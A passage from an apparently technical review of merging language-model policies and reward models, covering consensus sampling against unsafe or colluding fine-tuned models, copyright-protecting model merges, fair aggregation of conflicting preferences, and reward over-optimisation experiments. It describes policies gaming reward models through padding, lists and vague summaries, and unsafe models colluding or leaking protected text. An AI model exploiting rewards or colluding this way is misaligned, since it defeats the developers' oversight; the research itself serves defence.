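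Kalai and colleagues reply that a good language model keeps to the conventions it started with, so its choices aren't independent. If the first choice settled all the later ones, the overlap would stay at 80%. They also suggest using the method for short or tightly specified outputs, or having a small trusted model write the answer using hints from larger models. These ideas seem reasonable, but Kalai and colleagues don't test them on text.

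### Tests with language models

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested consensus sampling on text. In one experiment, they taught two models to end every response with a joke and to begin it with a label, "Eagle:" for one model and "Topaz:" for the other. Consensus sampling abstained on every request because any response with one model's label was very unlikely under the other model.

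In another experiment, they fine-tuned five models on harmful medical advice and a sixth on sound advice, then asked for 320 medical answers. They compared consensus sampling with two rules that work one token at a time. The first takes the minimum of the models' next-token probabilities and rescales it. The second starts from the probabilities of the model before fine-tuning. If all six fine-tuned models moved a token's probability in the same direction, the rule applies the smallest of their changes. Otherwise, it leaves that probability unchanged. An AI judge labelled the answers.

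| Method | Answers returned | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | 320 | 3 |
| Token-by-token minimum | 320 | 22 |
| Smallest agreed change from that model | 320 | 5 |
| Consensus sampling, $s = 1$ | 89 | 2 |

Consensus sampling gave the fewest harmful answers but left 72% of requests unanswered. The smallest-agreed-change rule gave nearly as few and answered every request. It can do this because it falls back on the original model wherever the specialists disagree, which helps only if the original model is safe. Neither token-by-token rule has the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues prove for complete responses.

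The choice of $s$ can greatly change how many requests consensus sampling answers. With one harmful and three sound specialists, it answered 2 of 80 medical requests at $s = 1$ and 78 of 80 at $s = 3$, and one of those 78 answers was harmful. At $s = 1$ a response needs similar probabilities under all four models, while at $s = 3$ it needs them under only two. Even $s = 1$ returned 326 of 360 answers on a task with short structured answers, which was to identify what a user wants from a voice assistant.

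Developers also need response probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Narang and colleagues used two services that list only the most likely next tokens, up to five for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and up to twenty for Kimi K2.6. They gave two copies of each model slightly different instructions about favourite animals. When they asked about this topic, the token-by-token minimum couldn't choose a next token on 31% and 22% of requests, because the two copies' lists had no token in common.

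Comparing final answers instead of full texts avoids both problems, at least where answers are short enough to match. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) samples several chains of reasoning, votes on the answer, and abstains if agreement falls below a threshold that limits the rate of confident errors. Agreement alone can still mislead. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studies groups of models that discuss medical questions over several rounds. When the researchers presented counter-evidence, wrong consensus answers flipped 14.0–26.5% of the time, against 3.3–5.5% for correct ones. The paper therefore bases abstention on how the consensus formed rather than on how far the final answers agree.

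### Answering every time

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that a refusal is useless to someone who wants a diagnosis or a working program. It proposes *reliable consensus sampling*, which runs the same $R$ attempts but never abstains. If all of them fail, it takes the $s$ rejected responses with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each response, it adds up the $k-s$ highest probabilities that the policies give it, and it returns the response with the largest total.

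The new bound on risk is the old one plus $(1-Z)^R \rho(U)$, where $\rho(U)$ is the chance that this last step returns an unsafe response. The paper treats the extra term as negligible for large $R$, but that requires $R$ to be large compared with $1/Z$. In the wording example with a hundred choices, $(1-Z)^R$ is still 0.8 at $R = 5$. Raising $R$ shrinks the extra term but weakens the first part of the bound.

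The last step chooses only among responses that the cautious rule rejected. In the A, B, C example, the procedure never rejects A, so after five failures it has only exploits to choose from. This raises the total probability of an exploit from 28% to 62%. The paper's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because two specialists can't contain a safe majority of one, but it does cover the image test. In that test, with $R = 3$, consensus sampling should abstain one time in eight. Reliable consensus sampling would return the image with the hidden number in about three quarters of those cases. The unsafe source gives that image a probability of 1, so that source wins the final comparison unless at least two of the three rejected images are normal.

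The new method does better in the paper's experiments, which measure how often the final response came from a safe model and count abstentions as failures. The table also gives the share from unsafe models, which is the remainder.

| Unsafe models | Method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | Consensus sampling | 20.39% | 7.82% | 71.79% |
| A minority | Reliable version | 82.88% | 17.12% | 0% |
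| Half | Consensus sampling | 15.83% | 11.65% | 72.52% |
| Half | Reliable version | 81.49% | 18.51% | 0% |
| Colluding | Consensus sampling | 1.45% | 15.60% | 82.95% |
| Colluding | Reliable version | 67.90% | 32.10% | 0% |

The reliable version delivered about twice as many responses from unsafe models as consensus sampling did when those models were a minority or colluded. But its answers were more likely to come from a safe model (83% against 72% with an unsafe minority, and 68% against 9% under collusion). Colluding models hurt consensus sampling by giving safe responses very low probabilities, which makes it less likely to accept them.

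The better method depends on how bad a refusal is compared with a harmful answer. For developers who want something in between, the paper suggests flipping a coin after $R$ failures to decide whether to abstain. The experiments provide little evidence about harmful text, because the researchers simulated the unsafe models by altering the probabilities of safe ones, and nobody judged the content of the responses.

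When probabilities aren't available, the paper proposes having each model score every candidate. This would make the method easier to deploy, but the proof relies on real response probabilities and doesn't apply to scores.

### The earlier use in copyright protection

The minimum rule comes from work on copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) split the training data in two so that each protected work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. For every work, one of the models is therefore not trained on it. The merged model is the normalised minimum of the two, which corresponds to consensus sampling with $s = 1$ and unlimited attempts. They prove that it reproduces a work at most $1/Z$ times as often as the model not trained on that work, where $Z$ is the overlap between the two models. If a work appears in $m$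 places, the developer needs $m+1$ models.

Suppose each model outputs its own memorised text half the time and otherwise draws from a shared distribution. The minimum is then the shared distribution, and neither text ever appears. The product gives the same result if each model assigns the other's text zero probability. If that probability is instead one in a trillion, a given text appears about once in 500 billion responses under the minimum and about once in 700,000 under the product. Vyas and colleagues offer the product as an alternative, but its guarantee is based on average KL divergence and is weaker for rare events like these.

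Another version starts from a model trained on all the data. It draws responses until it finds one whose probability under this model is not too much higher than under either half-data model. In a test on small images, the training set included many added copies of two pictures. The procedure rejected 3.5% of the generated images, and none of 2,000 final images copied either picture. In a test on text, taking the minimum one token at a time showed no loss of quality. The merged model's prediction loss was 3.16, compared with 3.20 for the separate models.

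Later work moved away from the minimum. *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) considers the rule for complete responses impractical because it takes too much computation, and argues that the token-by-token product fails because it ignores the text already generated. It instead uses a product whose weights change during the response. The model that assigns a higher probability to the text so far gets less weight for the next token, so neither model can reproduce a long passage on its own. This reduced copying by a factor of more than 25 in tests with models deliberately trained to memorise their training data.

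The rule also removes useful knowledge that only one model has. If a book is in only one half of the data, for example, the merged model can't answer questions about its plot, although copyright doesn't protect the facts of a plot summary in the way it protects the text (*SoK*, 2023). The guarantee also applies to only one response at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy it and still let a user recover protected text, a few bits per answer, through a fixed series of prompts. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in consensus sampling, where each answer can leak up to $\log_2(R+1)$ bits from the unsafe models.

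### Compared with the minimum of rewards

Training on the minimum reward produces a policy that never abstains. In the A, B, C example, that policy's responses have the same distribution as the answers consensus sampling gives when it does not abstain, so 42% of them are exploits. Consensus sampling at $R = 5$ returns an exploit 28% of the time, and the difference is entirely due to abstaining. Whether the distributions match depends on how the developer centres the rewards.

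Abstention does not protect against a flaw that all the specialists share. Adding response D, the padded answer that both reward models overrate, raises the specialists' overlap from 0.198 to 0.565. At $R = 5$ the procedure now abstains less than 2% of the time and returns D 80% of the time.

A developer combining reward estimates could try abstaining whenever the best available response has a low minimum reward. But preference comparisons don't determine the offset of each prompt's scores, so the same threshold could be strict for one prompt and lenient for another. Probabilities have a fixed scale, which is why the overlap between policies can signal when to abstain.

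Reward models can score text that no specialist would have written. Two paraphrases of a good answer can both score well under every reward model, even if each specialist strongly prefers a different one. Taking the minimum reward then favours both paraphrases, while taking the minimum of the policies gives both a low probability because each is unlikely under one specialist, and may return neither.

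## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

When reward models are noisy estimates of one goal, a good combining rule cancels their errors. If each reward model instead accurately scores responses for a different person or group, there may be no response that is right for everybody, and the developer has to decide how much each person's or group's wishes count.

### Why adding rewards needs a common scale

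Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant that can review their work bluntly, in a balanced way or gently. Ana's reward model scores the three reviews 4, 3 and 0, and Ben's scores them 0, 2 and 4. The totals are 4, 5 and 4, so the balanced review wins. Doubling Ben's scores changes their unit but not his preferences, since he still puts the balanced review halfway between the other two. Yet the totals become 4, 7 and 8, so the gentle review wins.

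Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that people's behaviour can't show what unit their rewards are measured in, because doubling all of someone's rewards leaves their best policy unchanged. Economists and moral philosophers have long doubted that any universal scale exists.

Preference comparisons set a scale that is poorly suited to combining different people's preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores measures how consistently someone picks one response over the other, so one person's consistent preference about something trivial can outweigh another's less consistent preference about something important.

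Merging policies removes additive constants, but it doesn't remove the unit. Doubling Ben's scores has the same effect on his specialist as halving β: it now gives the gentle review 98% of the time instead of 87%. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the merged policies are:

| Rule | Ben's scores | Blunt | Balanced | Gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, or training on the mean reward | Original | 27% | 45% | 27% |
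| Product, or training on the mean reward | Doubled | 8% | 35% | 57% |
| Mixture | Original | 37% | 19% | 44% |
| Mixture | Doubled | 36% | 14% | 50% |

If Ben's scores keep growing, the product eventually gives the gentle review nearly every time, but the mixture never gives it more than 51% of the time because Ben's specialist writes only half of the responses.

A developer can instead rescale everyone's rewards, for example so that each person's worst response scores 0 and their best scores 1. This makes the unit irrelevant, but gives someone who barely cares as much say as someone who cares a lot. GRPO's normalisation does something similar on every prompt, even if the developer didn't intend it.

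### What mixtures and products preserve

Statisticians were combining probability distributions long before language models existed, mostly to merge experts' forecasts. Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed this literature in *Combining Probability Distributions*. Statisticians call the mixture a linear pool and the product a logarithmic pool.

If all members have identical distributions, both rules return that distribution. But if members agree on the probability of only one outcome, the product can change that probability. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, describe two forecasters who both give a 50% chance of no rain. One thinks light rain is twice as likely as heavy rain, and the other thinks the reverse. Their product puts the chance of no rain slightly above 51%, because their disagreement about the kind of rain lowers the combined probability of rain.

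This effect can be large for long responses. Suppose two specialists both refuse a request half the time, always in the same words. When they help, they make 100 independent choices between two wordings, with one specialist splitting 60/40 and the other 40/60. The product over whole responses refuses 89% of the time. A mixture refuses half the time, and so does a token-by-token product if the first token determines whether the response is a refusal.

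According to a theorem in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014), when there are more than two outcomes, the mixture is the only kind of rule that preserves unanimity and makes the merged probability of any event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event.

The product has a different advantage, which is consistency under new evidence. Evidence multiplies the probability of each outcome $y$ by a factor $L(y)$, followed by normalisation. If everyone receives the same evidence and the weights sum to one, then

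$$\prod_i \big(\pi_i L\big)^{w_i} = L \prod_i \pi_i^{w_i},$$

so updating before merging gives the same result as updating afterwards. For policies, adding a reward has the same mathematical form as receiving evidence. A developer can therefore add a shared safety reward to every specialist or to their product, and the ideal result is the same. Genest, in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proves that under certain regularity conditions no other rule has this property. Dietrich and List consider the extra conditions technical and not compelling in themselves.

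The mixture lacks this consistency. Suppose the developer of Ana and Ben's assistant bans the gentle review. The product gives the balanced review 62% of the time whether the ban comes before or after merging. The mixture gives it 57% of the time if the ban comes before merging and 34% if it comes after. In the latter case, most of the responses the ban removes are Ben's, so his share of the mixture falls from 50% to 12%.

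Elkin and Pettigrew defend this kind of shift for forecasters. If someone thought a horse was unlikely to win yesterday's race and it won, perhaps they should have less influence on the forecast for today's race. This defence doesn't apply to preferences, because Ben didn't make a mistake by liking a review that the developer later banned.

No rule has all of these properties unless one member decides everything. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts a reply from Genest and Zidek, among others, that a merged distribution need not behave like a person's belief because it isn't any one person's belief.

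Dietrich and List argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. They think the mixture can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way to find the truth. To find the truth, they favour the product when members share information, and multiplication without averaging when members have separate information. If two experts start at 50% and independent evidence brings each to 90%, the combined evidence supports about 99%. The equivalent for policies is to train on the sum of the rewards instead of their mean. Summing makes sense for independent evidence about a shared goal, but Ana and Ben aren't supplying such evidence, so fairness is the more relevant standard for them.

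### Vetoes and mutual gains

If any member with positive weight gives a response zero probability, the product never gives that response. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) describes this as a veto over outcomes that a member absolutely detests. If every response is vetoed by at least one member, the product is undefined. No member has a veto in a mixture, which can give any response that at least one member with positive weight might give.

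Specialists trained with a KL penalty rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, and a low but nonzero probability has less effect as the group grows. Suppose one person's specialist makes a response a million times rarer. This divides the response's unnormalised probability by 1,000 in a group of two equally weighted people, but by only 1.15 in a group of 100. The veto therefore protects a member of a large group only if their specialist gives a response zero probability, in which case it works however small their weight is.

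Lee and colleagues also ask whether merging can leave every member better off, when each outcome's value to a member is the log-probability that the member's own distribution gives it. They prove that a mixture can never leave every member better off, but a product can if there are at least three outcomes. With a uniform reference policy, this log-probability is the member's reward divided by β, plus a constant.

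For example, suppose two people share a favourite response, which each person's specialist gives 60% of the time. Each specialist also has a second response that it gives nearly 40% of the time, but that the other specialist gives only once in a million. The product gives the shared favourite 99.8% of the time. This raises the average log-probability of the responses under each person's own specialist from −0.67 to −0.53, whereas the mixture lowers it to −3.25. But the gain comes from making the policy less random, and either person could do slightly better by always getting their favourite. The example is a reason to prefer the product to the mixture when people's favourites coincide, but weak evidence that they gain from merging at all.

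### The mixture as a fair lottery

A mixture picks one person at random to decide each response, so nobody has to compare Ana's points with Ben's, and neither of them can get more than their share of the draws by exaggerating their scores. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) note in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that this lottery is the only voting system involving chance that satisfies a well-known set of fairness conditions. The voters in their paper are moral theories, each weighted by the developer's degree of belief in it, but their scores also lack a common unit.

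The lottery can also miss an obvious compromise. Suppose three actions score 0, 99 and 100 under one theory, and 100, 99 and 0 under another. If the lottery draws either theory with equal probability and selects the action that scores highest under it, the average score under each theory is 50. The middle action would score 99 under both.

Ecoffet and Lehman also object that a theory with very little weight could still determine what the agent does. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.1% favours an action that is disastrous according to the others, such as shutting down the internet forever. If the agent draws a theory before every decision, the chance of drawing this one at least once in 1,000 decisions is 63%. Drawing once before deployment would reduce the risk, but they doubt that this would work in practice, since many teams would each make their own draw and every change to the weights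 would require another.

The lottery is easier to defend when the stakes are low and people use the system repeatedly. Ben can accept a blunt review on some days if Ana accepts a gentle one on others. That reasoning fails if a single response can do lasting harm, because fair chances beforehand don't compensate the person harmed. A product would make the disastrous action rare, but a member with a weight of only 0.1% could block an ordinary response by giving it zero probability.

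### Voting on policies

Alamdari and colleagues have people vote on policies, which avoids comparing their reward scales. The people agree on how actions change the world but have different reward functions. In principle, each person could rank every policy and an ordinary voting rule could combine the rankings, but there are far too many policies to list.

One solution is to measure ranks by volume. It represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides, and each person's expected reward is a linear function on it. A policy's rank for a person is the fraction of the shape's volume taken up by policies whose expected reward for that person is no higher. Doubling a person's rewards doesn't change this fraction.

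For Ana and Ben, the shape is a triangle with one corner for each review. *Max-quantile fairness*, one of the rules in *Policy Aggregation*, chooses the policy whose lowest rank across people is as high as possible. Here that policy gives the balanced review 89% of the time and the gentle one 11%, and Ana and Ben each like it at least as much as 60% of all policies. Doubling Ben's scores doesn't change which policy the rule chooses.

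Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always reaches at least $1/e$, or about 37%, for everyone. The average of all possible policies achieves this, and no higher guarantee is possible in general. That average does not depend on what people want, so their algorithm searches for the highest level that a policy can reach for everyone. They also adapt a rule based on proportional vetoes, in which a coalition of 40% of the people can rule out roughly 40% of the policies, and show that some policy always remains.

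Other voting rules are harder to compute. Choosing the policy that is optimal for the most people is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case efficiently), and so is approximating the best result closely. Finding the policy that the most people place above a fixed rank is also NP-hard if that rank is higher than 7/8. How hard it is to compute the Borda count, which adds up everyone's ranks, is an open question. Standard optimisation software still solved these problems in under ten minutes at the scale of the experiments.

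The experiments simulated inspectors who can monitor one of five warehouses at a time. People cared about different warehouses, and their penalties for incidents were on different scales. The table shows the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality, and the geometric mean, where higher is better. Both use each person's reward after rescaling it to run from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Geometric mean, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Geometric mean, 10 people |
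|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Highest reward for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

This test favours the voting rules because the rules in the first two rows used the original scales, which the researchers had made arbitrary, while the results are measured after rescaling. Adding the rescaled rewards might have done well too.

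Using volume also means that the result can depend on how many ways a response can be worded. Suppose the assistant can word the gentle review in two ways that Ana and Ben consider equally good. The extra option changes the shape, and the max-quantile policy now gives a gentle review 36% of the time instead of 11%, although nobody's preferences have changed. This matters because nearly every response from a language model has paraphrases. Ranking each response against samples from the reference policy would avoid the problem, as long as the extra wording didn't change the total probability of a gentle review.

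The environment had 243 states and six actions, and Alamdari and colleagues say that handling more than thousands of people, states or actions requires better algorithms. A language model has a separate state for every possible sequence of preceding text, which is too many to apply the method directly. People could probably also gain by misreporting their preferences, as they can under most voting rules.

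### Moral dilemmas in a gridworld

Ecoffet and Lehman tested summed values and two voting methods on small grid versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can divert it onto a track with one bystander. All harm counts under utilitarianism, but in this setup only harm that the agent causes counts under deontology, a family of rule-based theories.

Adding values fails in the same way it did for Ana and Ben. With five people on the track, the agent diverts the trolley if its belief in utilitarianism exceeds 20%. Scoring diversion as −10 instead of −1 under deontology represents the same preferences but raises the threshold to 71%.

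In *Nash voting*, each theory gets the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and the agent weights the votes by its belief in each theory. The theories learned to vote strategically, and both spent their whole budget on their favourite action, so the theory with more weight won however many people were on the track. When the agent faced two dilemmas in a row and the stakes of the second were unknown, the theories saved some votes and the stakes began to affect the outcome. Nash voting also handled compromises poorly. In another dilemma, utilitarianism favoured pushing a man in front of the trolley and deontology favoured doing nothing. The agent essentially never chose the middle option of diverting the trolley towards two people.

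*Variance voting* divides each theory's values by their typical spread before adding them. The unit no longer matters, and the agent took both the stakes and the compromise into account. But an option that every theory rejects can still change the outcome. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. This increased the spread of the utilitarian values far more than that of the deontological ones, so utilitarianism had less influence on the choice between the other two actions. In a simplified version with a single decision, where X ranges evenly from 1 to 10, adding the action raises the belief in utilitarianism that the agent needs before it saves five people from 57% to 89%. Removing options that every theory rejects would fix this case, but not one where a theory with a tiny weight likes the doomsday action.

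Arrow's theorem limits any replacement. A deterministic voting system that always respects unanimous preferences and is unaffected by irrelevant options must let one member decide everything. Variance voting violates the second condition. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting violates the first, though they don't prove it.

Each method was run only once per dilemma, and Nash voting was often unstable in training, so the exact boundaries between choices are uncertain. The failures of summed values and variance voting follow from the arithmetic, so they don't depend on those runs.

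A last dilemma reproduces the problem that Russell and Zimdars found with Q-learning. The agent must lie to a guard before it can push the man. The lie is wrong under deontology, and under utilitarianism it is useful only if the push follows. With Q-learning, the votes for utilitarianism were computed as if it would also control the next step, so the agent often lied and then didn't push, which is not the best outcome under either theory. With a version of Sarsa, the agent almost never did this.

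## Over-optimisation experiments with several reward models

When several reward models estimate the same goal, experiments can show which way of combining them works best. But detecting over-optimisation requires measuring true quality at many points during training, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive.

### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold score of the policy's responses.

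The gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. One formula fitted the results for best-of-n and another fitted reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two formulas, and a score of zero is the starting policy's average. Under the first formula, the score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the second, all the gain from training is lost at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for $n$ up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions for $n$ up to 60,000.

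Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so quality fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in quality with direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model. Training specialists with direct preference optimisation therefore doesn't avoid over-optimisation.

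Independent normal errors can't make quality fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward models' training data. They also found that the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The design lets researchers measure quality throughout training and compare combining rules on equal terms. But it counts the gold model's biases as quality. If the gold model overrates padding, a policy that pads its answers is scored as improved. Gao and colleagues call the gap between labels and what people want the main limitation of their work. This gap matters especially for tests of ensembles, because every member learns the same bias from the labels. The design tests only how well an ensemble corrects errors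 in copying the gold model. Researchers can also use gold scores to tune their methods, which a developer without a gold model can't do.

### Five reward models with different random seeds

Coste and colleagues used this design to test ensembles. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models. They trained reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same 46,000 prompts. The random seed changed only the order of the data and the initial weights of the layer that outputs the score. They ran the experiments both with the gold model's labels and with a quarter of those labels flipped.

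In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter reward models, all three combining rules beat the average single reward model. They raised the gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. No ensemble over-optimised with clean labels. With flipped labels, the gold score peaked and then declined under the mean, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent when Coste and colleagues trained a policy, which they did for 3,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it without noticeably reducing quality, and quality was still stable when they extended training to 10,000 steps. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation required β = 0.2, which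 made the final policy much worse.

Disagreement between members helps explain why the penalty worked. With flipped labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was moving towards responses that only some members overrated.

Coste and colleagues also measured how often the final response obtained with each ensemble had a higher gold score than the one obtained with a single reward model. These results are for flipped labels and λ = 0.5.

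| Method | Size of each reward model | Mean | Mean − λ × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The minimum scored 58.3% in best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter models and 57.9% in PPO with the 7-million-parameter models, about the same as the variance penalty. The penalty scored 7 to 8 points higher than the mean in PPO, but at most 4 points higher in best-of-n.

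The PPO results are also relevant to the choice between merging rewards and merging policies. For the single-model baseline, Coste and colleagues trained a separate policy on each of the five reward models and averaged the results. A mixture of those five policies would exactly match this average, while training on the mean reward should ideally match their product. The PPO rows for the mean therefore estimate how often an ideal product would beat the mixture, which is about half the time with the smallest reward models and 56% of the time with the largest. Coste and colleagues didn't merge the five policies, so the experiment can't show how close a real product would come to the ideal one.

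Ensembles of four did almost as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three were noticeably worse. Picking the best single reward model in advance would not have been a good substitute for an ensemble. With the 44-million-parameter models and clean labels, the model with the highest validation loss was not over-optimised, while others with lower losses were.

The sample answers show a weakness of judging by gold score. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policies trained on ensembles repeated themselves less, and Coste and colleagues considered their answers strong. But the one trained with the variance penalty put Seattle–Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city, and the one trained on the minimum put it 43 miles away. The airport is about 14 miles south of Seattle, so the repetitive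 answer's figure of 10 miles was more accurate than either.

### Human labels and separate pretraining runs

The reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether this made them too similar. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The versions differed only in random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They could build one kind of ensemble from five pretraining runs and another from five fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained model.

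The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the source. For the first two, the reward models learned from human preferences, so Eisenstein and colleagues used the penalty on each pair's total score, with η = 0.01, to make the scores comparable. The third task used absolute labels, which need no correction. They evaluated the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data, and again with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data.

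On ordinary test data the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point or less. They diverged when used to choose between many responses. When two of the largest reward models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they didn't. The chosen summary's average score was 2.88 under the reward model that picked it, 2.63 under models with the same pretraining and 2.35 under models with different pretraining. Rescoring with models from the same pretraining run therefore revealed less than half as much overstatement as rescoring with models from different runs.

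According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving used disagreement in an ensemble of reward models in 2022 to choose which comparisons to label next, but this worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suggested that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model.

The next table gives best-of-n results, with 64 candidates for Reddit summaries and 32 for conversations. Each figure is how often the larger T5 reward model scored the chosen response higher than one from the policy before reward training.

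| Ensemble and rule | Summaries, 220M | Summaries, 3B | Conversation, 220M | Conversation, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different pretraining, mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.2% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, mean − standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 74.8% | 79.7% |
| Different pretraining, median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 74.9% | 79.8% |
| Different pretraining, minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 74.1% | 79.2% |
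| Same pretraining, mean | 70.0% | 87.3% | 74.1% | 80.5% |
| Average single reward model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 77.9% |

When the ensembles used the mean of their reward estimates, different pretraining added 1 to 3 points. PaLM 2 also rated both kinds of ensemble above single reward models. Its ratings clearly favoured different pretraining for summaries, but not for conversations.

For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy at several values of β. This table gives the best score at any β, as judged by the larger T5 model. SD is standard deviation.

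| Task and size | Average single reward model | Same pretraining, mean | Same pretraining, mean − SD | Different pretraining, mean | Different pretraining, mean − SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.36 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Summaries, 770M | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 2.02 |
| Summaries, 3B | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.17 | 2.37 | 2.40 |
| Conversation, 220M | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
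| Conversation, 770M | 1.83 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Conversation, 3B | 2.32 | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.65 | 2.69 |

Every ensemble beat the average single reward model, and using members with different pretraining nearly always helped. But with the smallest reward models, even these more diverse ensembles over-optimised when β was low. On Reddit summaries, reducing β to 0.01 lowered the score from −0.34 to −0.82 when the ensemble used the mean reward, and from −0.25 to −0.96 when it penalised disagreement. With single reward models, the score fell to −1.78. PaLM 2 detected more over-optimisation than the T5 judge did, which suggests that a judge trained on the same preference data as the reward models misses some of the errors it shares with them.

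On the third task, factual consistency, ensembles helped only slightly and different pretraining made little difference.

### Whether penalising disagreement beats the mean

The two sets of experiments had different results. Penalising disagreement clearly beat the mean in Coste and colleagues' PPO runs. In Eisenstein and colleagues' twelve reinforcement learning comparisons, the penalty beat the mean five times, lost six times and tied once. In best-of-n it led only on Reddit summaries with the smallest reward models, by 1 point.

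The most likely reason is the noise Coste and colleagues added by flipping a quarter of the labels. Although all five members saw the same flipped labels, they disagreed much more from the start than members trained on clean labels. Random errors of this kind differ between members, so a penalty for disagreement can counteract them. The larger reward models in *Helping or Herding?* were more accurate, and their remaining errors may have been mostly shared. In that case, subtracting the standard deviation lowers the scores of some good responses and gives little protection. To explain why the cautious rules did best with small reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues also suggest that variance matters more there.

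Other differences between the experiments could have contributed. Coste and colleagues penalised the variance and chose λ by gold score, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted one standard deviation throughout. Tuning probably isn't the main explanation, because Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well. Coste and colleagues also searched over far more candidates, up to 12,500 compared with 64.

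With flipped labels, the minimum did about as well as the variance penalty. With human labels, it was the worst of the four rules in three of the four best-of-n columns above, and Eisenstein and colleagues judged it worse overall. The mean therefore seems the better default for reasonably accurate reward models. A penalty for disagreement is more useful when the labels are noisy or the reward models are small, especially if the policy can move far from the reference.

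### Exploits that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for changes in style that their best ensembles failed to prevent. In the conversation data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. About half of the policy's responses were lists after reinforcement learning on the mean of five reward models with different pretraining. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the passages copied from the original post became about twice as long. Policies trained for factual consistency learned to write short summaries with few numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

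Training on the individual members produced similar changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses like those in the training data, but underestimate it for very different ones. All the members may extrapolate in the same way, and the policy then moves towards responses to which they give similar but wrong scores.

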